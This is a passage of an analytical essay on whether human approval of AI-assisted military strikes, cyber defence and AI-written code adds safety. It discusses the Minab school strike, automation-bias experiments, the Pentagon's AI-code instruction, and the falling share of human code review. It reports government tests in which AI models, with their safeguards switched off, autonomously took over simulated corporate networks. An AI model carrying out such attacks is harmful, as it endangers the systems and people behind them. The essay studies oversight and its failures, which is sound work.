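Officers did not have to make all the first day's decisions on that day. Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. Three or four people could give 1,000 targets half an hour each within a month. But an early review can go out of date. On that first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students, and American investigators found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times report cited in the Arms Control Association's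 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Innovator raises outdated data as one possible cause. If that is right, a check shortly before the strike might have prevented it.

Montgomery also estimated that the military could prepare its next strike in under four hours. A half-hour review would take about an eighth of a four-hour cycle, and crews could arm and fuel aircraft in the meantime. The delay would matter more against a mobile missile launcher that drives away minutes after firing. But for most fixed targets, a reviewer has only 20 seconds because commanders assigned too few reviewers. If approval adds no safety in those cases, the cause is staffing more than human ability, although extra time helps only if reviewers use it to check.

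### How quickly attackers exploit software flaws

The Cipher Brief essay bases much of its cyber case on Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers. The tracker measures the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it. According to the essay, the average time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and will reach one minute by 2028. If attackers needed only a minute, a defender who spent an hour approving a repair would be too late.

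According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the project counts the days between each flaw's publication date in an American government database and the date given in catalogues of confirmed attacks. It drops the longest and shortest 5% of these intervals and averages the rest. The average falls from 830 days for flaws catalogued under 2018 to 21 days for 2025 and 2.4 days for early 2026. The last figure is still above the one-day mark that the essay says attackers have passed.

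Some of this fall reflects changes in record-keeping. The American cyber agency, CISA, only began its catalogue in November 2021. If attackers exploited a 2018 flaw within a week, but the earliest record dates from the catalogue's launch, the interval looks three years too long. Zero Day Clock partly corrects this by taking some earlier dates from a database of exploit code.

The newest figures have the opposite bias. At the time of an audit on 11 May 2026, the year's 44 exploited flaws had been public for little more than four months at most, so the data could not yet include any 2026 flaw that attackers first exploit after a year. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* describes a chart on which no 2026 flaw stayed unexploited beyond six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from 2025. One would expect this difference if the slower cases were still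 missing.

jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) adds that the official publication date is often not when a flaw became public. If people were already discussing a flaw for a month before the database listed it, an attack in that month would wrongly seem to have come before disclosure. For 2024, the tracker showed 320 "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploited before or on the day of disclosure, while the blogger's own database showed 89. The blogger works on a competing product, but the objection about dates is sound.

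Other measures also show attackers getting faster, but by differing amounts. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google's researchers put the average for 2018 at 63 days. Zero Day Clock's figure for the same year is more than ten times as high. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time until CISA lists a flaw fell from 8.5 days to 5.

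The forecast of one minute is even less certain. An early description of the method by Zero Day Clock gives this formula for the time to exploitation (TTE):

TTE(year) = a × e^(−b × (year − 2018))

Here a is the starting value and b sets how fast the time shrinks, so it falls by the same percentage every year. The project fits both numbers to past data. If record-keeping makes the early intervals too long and the recent ones too short, the curve will fall too steeply and the forecast will be too low.

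Faster approval cannot stop attacks that begin before a patch exists, so these attacks do little to support the case against human approval. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security company Mandiant, estimates that attackers exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before its patch is released (Kutscher, 2026). Approval time matters once a patch is ready and attackers are still looking for unpatched machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. That leaves time for a half-hour review, unless AI produces more patches than reviewers can read.

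Another of Kutscher's findings better supports the machine-speed argument. Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking in and another taking over to steal or encrypt data. The median time between break-in and takeover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A defender who needs a person's consent to disconnect an infected computer will usually miss that window. But according to the same report, victims take a median of 14 days to discover an intrusion. In most of these cases, faster approval would have saved far less time than faster detection.

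### Automated attacks in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well AI can attack networks by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the next round of results, in May, showed 6 successes in 10 attempts.

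AISI then built a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had taken over this network in every completed run (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They ran experiments and built their own tools.

The attacks needed no human help but took hours. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender who noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had time to ask a person for approval before disconnecting a machine.

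The test could not show whether such a defender would have won, because the network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The NCSC said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and later models may be faster.

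In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, and two later models exceeded that rate. People can also mistake this trend, AISI's best known, for a measure of speed, but "length" here means the time a human expert would need. A model may take one hour or 30 to complete a 20-hour task, so the trend shows that models can do harder work but not that defenders have less time to respond.

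The low cost of these attacks may be a bigger threat to human approval than their speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker with similar costs could launch 1,000 runs for about $168,000. Each run might leave defenders hours to respond, but together they would overwhelm a team that approved every response by hand. Hiring more analysts would help, but adding runs would probably cost the attacker less.

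### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

Jamming is another obstacle for drone operators, who may decide quickly enough but cannot send their decision once the link is cut. According to *Human vs. Machine*, drones in Ukraine mostly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and steer themselves during the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). They rarely use it to select targets independently.

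Terminal guidance allows individual approval because the operator approves the target before losing the link, even if nobody can call off the attack afterwards. Individual approval becomes impossible when the drone has to find its target after losing contact. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, but warns that unintended attacks are most likely when nobody can recall the weapon.

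The article gives no hit rates, so it does not show how much terminal guidance helps or how often it guides a drone to the wrong target. It gives stronger evidence of why Ukraine wants more autonomy. Frontline units have 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. Ukraine wants more autonomy to protect the operators it has and make up for those it cannot recruit, and it would want this even if its operators were fast enough.

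The shortage of personnel also makes it harder to keep up with reviews by adding staff. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 6,000 hours, or 150 people working 40 hours a week. The United States could easily find 150 reviewers. Ukraine could station them far from the front and would not need to review the many detections that never lead to a strike, but it would still be taking people from its army.

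### Whether speed decides the outcome

Speed can decide an engagement, as when a ship fires too late, without deciding the war. The Cipher Brief makes the much stronger claim that full human control against an adversary operating at machine speed "guarantees" defeat. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Yet in November 2026, more than eight months after the first strikes, a headline in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported that Iran claimed to have hit an American base in Kuwait. If the claim is true, even an extremely fast campaign had not ended Iran's ability to fight back.

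This is weak evidence, since a slower campaign might have gone worse. According to PBS, Hegseth said two weeks into the war that Iran was firing 90% fewer missiles and 95% fewer drones. Speed may well have contributed, because launchers are easier to destroy before they move. But the figures do not show how much of the decline a half-hour review would have prevented, and planners had studied many of the early targets long before.

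Opponents who drop human approval also suffer from their machines' errors. A weapon that attacks a decoy wastes ammunition, and one that misidentifies an aircraft may shoot down a friendly pilot. ARI notes that older automated defences have caused tragic accidents, and that software trained on one region's images can fail badly in another. An enemy that learns how a system chooses targets can also try to fool it.

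Any army suffers when it wastes missiles or shoots down its own aircraft, but killing civilians may do a government much less harm if it faces no independent courts, free press or critical allies. An opponent's fear of error is therefore least reliable as a restraint on the mistakes that human approval is most needed to prevent.

The third reply is that two fast systems might escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed boats into the same strait. One navy's boats jam any radar that locks onto them. The other navy's boats treat jamming as the start of an attack and fire at its source. Each commander has chosen a defensible rule, but a routine radar check could start a gunfight within seconds. Neither navy could have discovered this by testing, because neither has the other's software. If either rule had required a person's approval, the delay that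 proponents of machine speed consider a drawback would have given someone time to notice the mistake and stop the exchange before anyone fired.

No publicly known war has begun in this way, so the case for this reply rests mostly on reasoning about how such systems would interact. The Innovator describes an experiment in which researchers at King's College put AI models into 21 simulated nuclear crises. In 95% of the simulations, the models used nuclear escalation as another way to gain an advantage, not only as a last resort. That is a good reason not to let those models command nuclear forces, but evidence about their judgment does not show whether fast systems would act too quickly for people to supervise.

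The risk of escalation also depends on what the machine does. A gun that destroys a missile just before it hits a ship harms nobody on the other side and gives them little new reason to retaliate. Software that strikes back at a foreign radar or server gives them a stronger reason, especially if it has picked the wrong target. Waiting a few minutes for approval will also usually do less harm there than on a ship with a missile 20 seconds away.

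## Whether a human approver exercises judgment

The remaining premise of the machine-speed argument is that a person who cannot verify a machine's work adds no safety by approving it. This is close to a truism, since removing someone who approves whatever the machine proposes changes little except the timing. But the argument also assumes that the people who approve strikes are usually and unavoidably in this position, which is a question of fact.

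### Nominal and effective approval

An approval is effective if the approver would have refused a wrong proposal, and nominal if they would have approved it anyway. An effective approval requires the information and time to judge the proposal, and real power to refuse it.

A human approver needs information that would look different if the machine were wrong. An analyst who sees only coordinates and the label "military compound" will see the same thing whether the building holds sailors or schoolchildren. A recent satellite photograph would look different in the two cases, but the analyst would need a few minutes to study it. The approver also needs to be free to refuse, which takes more than a "reject" button. A lieutenant whose commander treats every refusal as obstruction has the formal power to refuse but good reason not to use it.

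The same approval step can prevent one kind of mistake but not another. A military lawyer who weighs expected civilian deaths may stop an excessive strike on a barracks. But if the file wrongly identifies a school as a barracks, the lawyer will rely on the wrong casualty estimate. Even an operator with two seconds to approve a burst of anti-rocket fire could avoid hitting a friendly helicopter if they already knew it was about to take off. Evaluating human review therefore requires asking which mistakes the reviewer could have caught, as well as whether a review took place.

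Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make an approval a formality even when the approver has the information, time and authority to exercise judgment. It causes errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

### Two experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds per picture.

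In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an adviser, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was correct.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to people's tendency to overrate their understanding of subjects they know a little about. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Harder pictures raised the rate by three or four percentage points, and describing the AI as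 extensively tested raised it by about two.

These effects are fairly small, and they are effects on how often participants changed their answers, not on how often they were wrong. About half the advice was correct, so a participant who switched was often correcting an error.

A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measured mistakes directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. The study compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only rounds in which the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to prove it. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the study estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%)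 and civilians 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to the adviser's record, as an army would want its officers to do. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate either way.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% during practice against 52% for the civilians. Since the question had only two answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the machine's. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this, but not for any difference in effort. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

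Both error rates probably understate how easily the advice misled people, because they appear to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the bad advice agreed with it. In those rounds, the participant had no correct answer to abandon.

The paper also reports that people in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This finding is less reliable because the paper seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be about 519 rounds with advice, and the paper counts 516.

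### From the laboratory to a target list

The participants had one large advantage over an officer who approves targets from a software-generated list. They committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the officer sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate one.

The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. So although better targeting software makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones can be harder for people to catch. A system that has been right 99 times may get less scrutiny the hundredth time than a mediocre one would.

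Other differences could bias the results in either direction. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and earned 0.1% of their course marks for it. Nobody would die if they were wrong, which may have made them careless, but they also weren't exhausted, under fire or being rushed by a general. Most target reviews allow more than ten seconds, but few offer a guide that shows exactly which features separate a right answer from a wrong one.

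The experiment could record people following bad advice, but its most serious gap is that it did not test whether they would miss a problem the machine failed to flag. In the best-documented targeting error of 2026, the software appears to have misled people by failing to flag a problem.

### Patriot, Lavender and Minab

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The human failure therefore lay at least partly in how the army had organised the work. Crews who left the system on its defaults needed a reason to interrupt it, and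 a false identification gave them a reason to let it continue. The accidents don't show that a crew trained to expect false identifications would also have fired.

The facts about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on people in Gaza for suspected fighters, are much less certain. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied this, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

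Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports that checks lasted seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say that Lavender's use instead depended on how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. If the officers were right, the approval was nominal, because confirming that a target is male does not show that he is a fighter. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the more important human decision came earlier, when commanders set the required level of confidence. A lower level would produce more names, including more innocent people for each reviewer to identify.

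More is known about the strike on the school in Minab, mostly from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to reporters. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school, which stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Other counts are somewhat higher.

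American records still listed the site as a Guard facility, although the change was easy to see. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

Planners fed the outdated record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school was among the targets recommended for the first day of the war. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this.

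Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times quotes former military officials who blame humans, not AI, because people had maintained the outdated data. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. On the present evidence, the error was already in a database, and the software quickly carried it to a strike list.

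Even though Maven worked as specified, its design contributed to the error if its speed and polish led staff to assume that someone or something had checked the record. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the function told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that software could do at least part of what staff had believed Maven was doing.

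People approved the strike on the Minab site. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally review targets. But nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams looked at the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials also chose not to involve the group in planning. Its reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and officials could not say whether one would have saved the school.

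A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It also "found reasonable grounds to believe" that the attack was a war crime, though Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that this conclusion is not binding. The Pentagon has not answered in detail. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to withhold the Pentagon's own findings until after the elections, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published them by early December. The full findings could still change the account of who checked what.

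In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The analyst had the knowledge and time to catch the error, but no way to stop a strike that others would plan seven years later. The people who could have stopped it either did not look or did not have the analyst's note. When several people review a strike in sequence, each may also assume that another has checked, so adding a nominal approval can make the strike less safe by falsely reassuring the other reviewers.

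### Human error and human refusal

People also make targeting errors when no machine is involved. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. His sources had seemed independent, but all of them supported the wrong conclusion.

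He thinks software that flags contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His own mistake supports his narrower view that machines and people could check each other, but it does not prove that the final decision should stay with a person, since a person made the mistake.

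Sometimes the human makes the error. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

Stanislav Petrov remains the best-known case of a person who refused to trust a dangerous machine. The Soviet warning system reported five missiles, but he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. He was judging a warning, not approving an attack, and other people would still have had to order any retaliation. But he had a source of information apart from the machine and only one case to consider, and the Minab reviewers seem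 to have lacked both.

Cases like his are probably more common than the public record suggests. Reporters can investigate the bodies and wreckage left by a mistaken strike, but they have nothing to investigate when an analyst takes a school off a target list. Armed forces may know how many proposals their reviewers reject and how often the reviewers are right, but they rarely publish these figures. The well-known disasters are therefore evidence that human approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

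### What a lower catch rate costs

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects. A short formula shows why it matters:

wrong strikes = proposals × machine's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong targets lets 40 through. If haste or misplaced trust reduces the catch rate to 10%, 90 get through. A person reviews every target in both cases, but more than twice as many wrong strikes go ahead in the second.

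The table repeats the calculation for more accurate software. All the rates are invented because no published study appears to have measured a catch rate in combat.

| Machine's error rate | Wrong proposals per 1,000 | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 60% | Wrong strikes if reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 9 |

If engineers cut the software's error rate from 10% to 5% and reviewers relax as a result, wrong strikes rise from 40 to 45. At an error rate of 1%, even inattentive reviewers approve only nine wrong strikes, so a large enough improvement in the software can outweigh the loss of attention.

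A catch rate of 10% may also mean less than it appears to, because a reviewer who rejected one proposal in ten at random would achieve it. Of the 1,000 targets, this reviewer would reject 10 wrong ones and 90 sound ones, and 10% of the remaining 900 strikes would still be wrong. The premise that approval adds no safety fits this reviewer well, apart from the reduction in the number of strikes, but it doesn't fit the one who catches 60%. An army that finds its reviewers catch only 10% could decide to drop the review, but it should first find out why they miss so much.

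### What lets a reviewer catch mistakes

An approver most needs independent information. At Minab, a second official reading the same outdated database entry would have repeated the first one's mistake, while a recent photograph could have exposed it. Getting independent information is harder when AI produces both the proposal and the case for it. Military Times reports that Claude, working inside Maven, ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who starts from that draft may be checking the wording of an argument whose facts came from the same outdated record.

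Reviewers should also record their own judgment before they see the machine's, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. That would be impractical for every detection in hours of drone video, but for a building on a strike list, an analyst could look at the latest image and write down what the building appears to be before opening the software's label. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people verify an output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can backfire, because people may trust a machine more without understanding it better.

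ARI's proposed minimum time for a human decision is five seconds, which commanders could waive. It argues that without a few seconds, the operator becomes a rubber stamp. That is true, but an operator can still be a rubber stamp with five seconds, which may be enough time to notice a bus on a video feed but not to find out that a former barracks became a school. The civilians in the aircraft study scored only 52% in practice rounds with no time limit, so time helps only people who know what to look for. ARI's other proposal, to require suppliers to document a system's known failure modes before the government buys it, would do more to help reviewers know where to direct their attention.

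Reviewers also need few enough cases to examine each one properly. The reviewer-hours calculated in the previous section suggest that the United States could usually supply enough staff, but one remaining civilian-harm specialist could not have reviewed a thousand first-day targets. If staff are short, commanders could send the riskiest proposals for full review, such as those that target buildings near homes or rely on records that nobody has updated for years. The Minab site would have qualified because its record had gone years without an update.

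A reviewer's real power to refuse a strike depends on what happens after a refusal. The reviewer risks little if a doubtful target is sent back for a new photograph while aircraft attack a different target, but even a confident officer may hesitate to delay an opening attack that the president has demanded. Commanders can reduce this pressure by treating silence as a refusal, so that every strike requires positive confirmation of the target, and by not judging reviewers on how many targets they approve.

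An armed force can test its review process by planting known mistakes in the target lists it uses for exercises, such as a clinic labelled as a command post, and counting how many its reviewers find. This would also cover errors of omission, which the West Point study could not measure. The test would not reproduce the fear or fatigue of war, and reviewers who suspect a test may pay unusual attention. But a unit that misses nine out of ten planted mistakes in an exercise has little reason to expect its reviewers to do better in combat.

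## Human review of code written by AI

An officer who reviews a target list can stop a wrong strike, but the software that proposed the strike may repeat the mistake on every later list. Someone who reviews the software's code can remove the fault before any operator sees the results.

Suppose a loitering munition's software breaks off an attack if it detects people within 50 metres of the target. A programmer asks an AI to make the software faster, and the new version measures the 50 metres from the munition instead. The munition still finds radars and stays within its assigned area. But a kilometre from impact, it detects nobody within 50 metres of itself, so it continues the attack even if people are standing beside the radar.

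A cyber tool can go wrong in the same way. After a careless rewrite, a program that should delete files only on listed military computers may delete files everywhere if the list is missing. Whoever approved either change probably didn't realize they were deciding who might get hurt.

Software teams usually make these decisions through code review. A programmer, or now an AI, submits a proposed change, called a pull request. Someone else reads it, comments on any problems and approves it, and then the team merges it into the product.

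### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also called Instruction 8430.01, contains the Pentagon's rules for AI-written code, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August. Most of the instruction's 37 pages concern building and buying software faster, and about two deal with AI.

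The instruction classes AI-generated code as "unverified input", so nobody may assume it works just because a capable model wrote it. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to "security- or safety-critical functionality". Developers and their teams remain fully accountable for code they generate or modify with AI. Each project must also record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test its software.

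All AI-generated code, critical or not, must go through the "same or similar" review and testing as code that people write. Before it enters the codebase, it needs an explicit review for security holes, safety implications, logical errors and subtle bugs. This rule does not require the reviewer to be a person, so an AI could apparently review ordinary functions.

Even for critical functions, the instruction is vague about what a human review involves. It sets no minimum review time and does not require approvers to show that they understood the change or to be someone other than the developer who prompted the AI. The instruction requires training on AI-generated code for "appropriate members of development teams", but an engineer who scrolls through 2,000 lines and clicks "approve" may still have complied, unless the engineer's service has stricter rules.

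Under the "same or similar" standard, each line also gets less attention as the amount of code grows. Kurt Jarvis, the technology chief of an Air Force software directorate, said that he had kept the same quality checks for AI-written code and was running them more often and faster, according to GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. That works for automated tests, but people cannot speed up their reading to match the amount of code an AI writes.

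If the munition with the faulty distance check hit a bus queue, investigators could learn from the required records which model had written the code. The Department of War also requires evidence of secure-code reviews, but a reviewer's name and a date might be enough to satisfy this. Investigators would then know whom to hold accountable, but not whether that person had read the faulty line.

### Which functions and weapons it covers

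The requirement for human approval depends on the word "critical", but the instruction's glossary does not define "security-critical" or "safety-critical". The instruction also does not name anyone to decide which functions qualify. It requires each military department or agency to set up its own risk-based review and to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level". A development team with a deadline could therefore end up deciding whether its own change needs a human reviewer.

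The munition's distance check is clearly a safety function. The confidence threshold for classifying a shape as a radar is harder to categorize. If it were lowered from 0.95 to 0.85, the software would detect more radars but also mistake more similar-looking objects for radars. Engineers might disagree about whether this change is safety-critical or performance tuning.

Target recognition would probably count as a "mission critical function", a separate category that the instruction takes from another Pentagon policy. Software in that category needs assurance that matches its importance, but under the instruction, as much of that assurance as possible should be automated. Being in the category does not by itself make human approval mandatory. A clearer rule would require human approval for any change that affects what a weapon may attack, where it may attack or when it must stop.

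The instruction covers weapon software because it applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle", including firmware and embedded systems in devices such as missiles. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it has no general exemption for cyber tools. Code that shuts down a foreign power station can therefore be exempt from the weapons directive's senior review, but a person must still approve an AI's changes to the code's critical functions.

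The instruction's main exclusion is software that the Pentagon funds as research or prototypes. The instruction applies once such software moves into acquisition or operational use, but by then an AI may already have written much of it. Since the human-approval rule refers to "changes", a programme manager might apply it only to changes made after that move. It would make more sense to treat the whole prototype as unverified until someone has reviewed it, but the text is ambiguous. Military departments and agencies can also request exceptions, and the instruction sets no criteria for these.

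Code review also covers only part of what a modern weapon does. A neural network's ability to recognise a radar is stored in a large set of numbers, which a reviewer cannot read the way they read code. For AI-enabled capabilities, the instruction requires performance benchmarks before deployment and monitoring afterwards. The important human decisions are then which images to test the network on and how many errors to accept.

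*Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, draft guidance on the Pentagon website Code.mil, would bar generative AI from writing executable logic for weapons or other safety-critical software. Instruction 8430.01 is much less strict and aims to help teams adopt AI "in mission-critical software development contexts". Because the instruction is official policy and the guidance is a draft, a team that lets AI write targeting code and has a person approve it appears to be following the rules.

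### How review changed at one company

The best measurements of how AI affects code review come from a civilian company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized maker of customer-support software from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

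Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total amount of human review increased, though these percentages don't show it. The table applies them to a starting volume of 100 pull requests, assuming that all the figures share roughly the same baseline.

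| Pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With a human-written review comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |

According to these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but nine times as many went without any human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may read a good change carefully and have nothing to say about it, so the figures do not prove that these reviewers stopped reading.

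He and colleagues found no obvious harm from this. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings support the view that a team can do without much of its human review. But the researchers caution that their measures miss some defects and incidents, and conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

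The absence of visible harm is weaker evidence that code works in weapons than in customer support software. Customers complain when support software breaks, but nobody may notice a fault in a munition's distance check until the munition attacks a radar with people nearby, which could take years in peacetime.

AI companies have gone further in letting AI write their code. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson said AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by June the company's figure was 80% and human review had become the constraint on its work. These figures only measure who writes the code, so a company could in principle still have people read all of it.

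At least some people at AI companies now rarely read code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen.

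Engineers at a Navy weapons centre report much more resistance to AI-written code. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, said its teams reject about 70% of it before it reaches production, according to GovCIO, which suggests that they feel free to refuse it. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, likes using the rejection rate as a measure and expects "some ugly code" from anyone who accepts everything.

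However, the 70% is one official's estimate, and it is not clear what counts as a rejection. It could include a programmer ignoring an automatic suggestion, which takes a second, or a reviewer turning down a finished module, which may take a day. The figure also does not measure how many faults remain in the 30% that the teams accept. If the teams read everything in full, they read more than three lines for each one they keep, which leaves less time to find those faults.

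### Half a million lines in eleven days

A recent conversion of a large program shows how much faster AI can write code than people can read it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, the set of tools he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in Claude's success.

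According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude working in parallel rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. The result did not yet compile, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The initial port took 11 days in all, according to Sumner (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If a person had to read the original source at 300 lines an hour, the labour would be:

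535,496 lines ÷ 300 lines an hour ≈ 1,785 reviewer-hours

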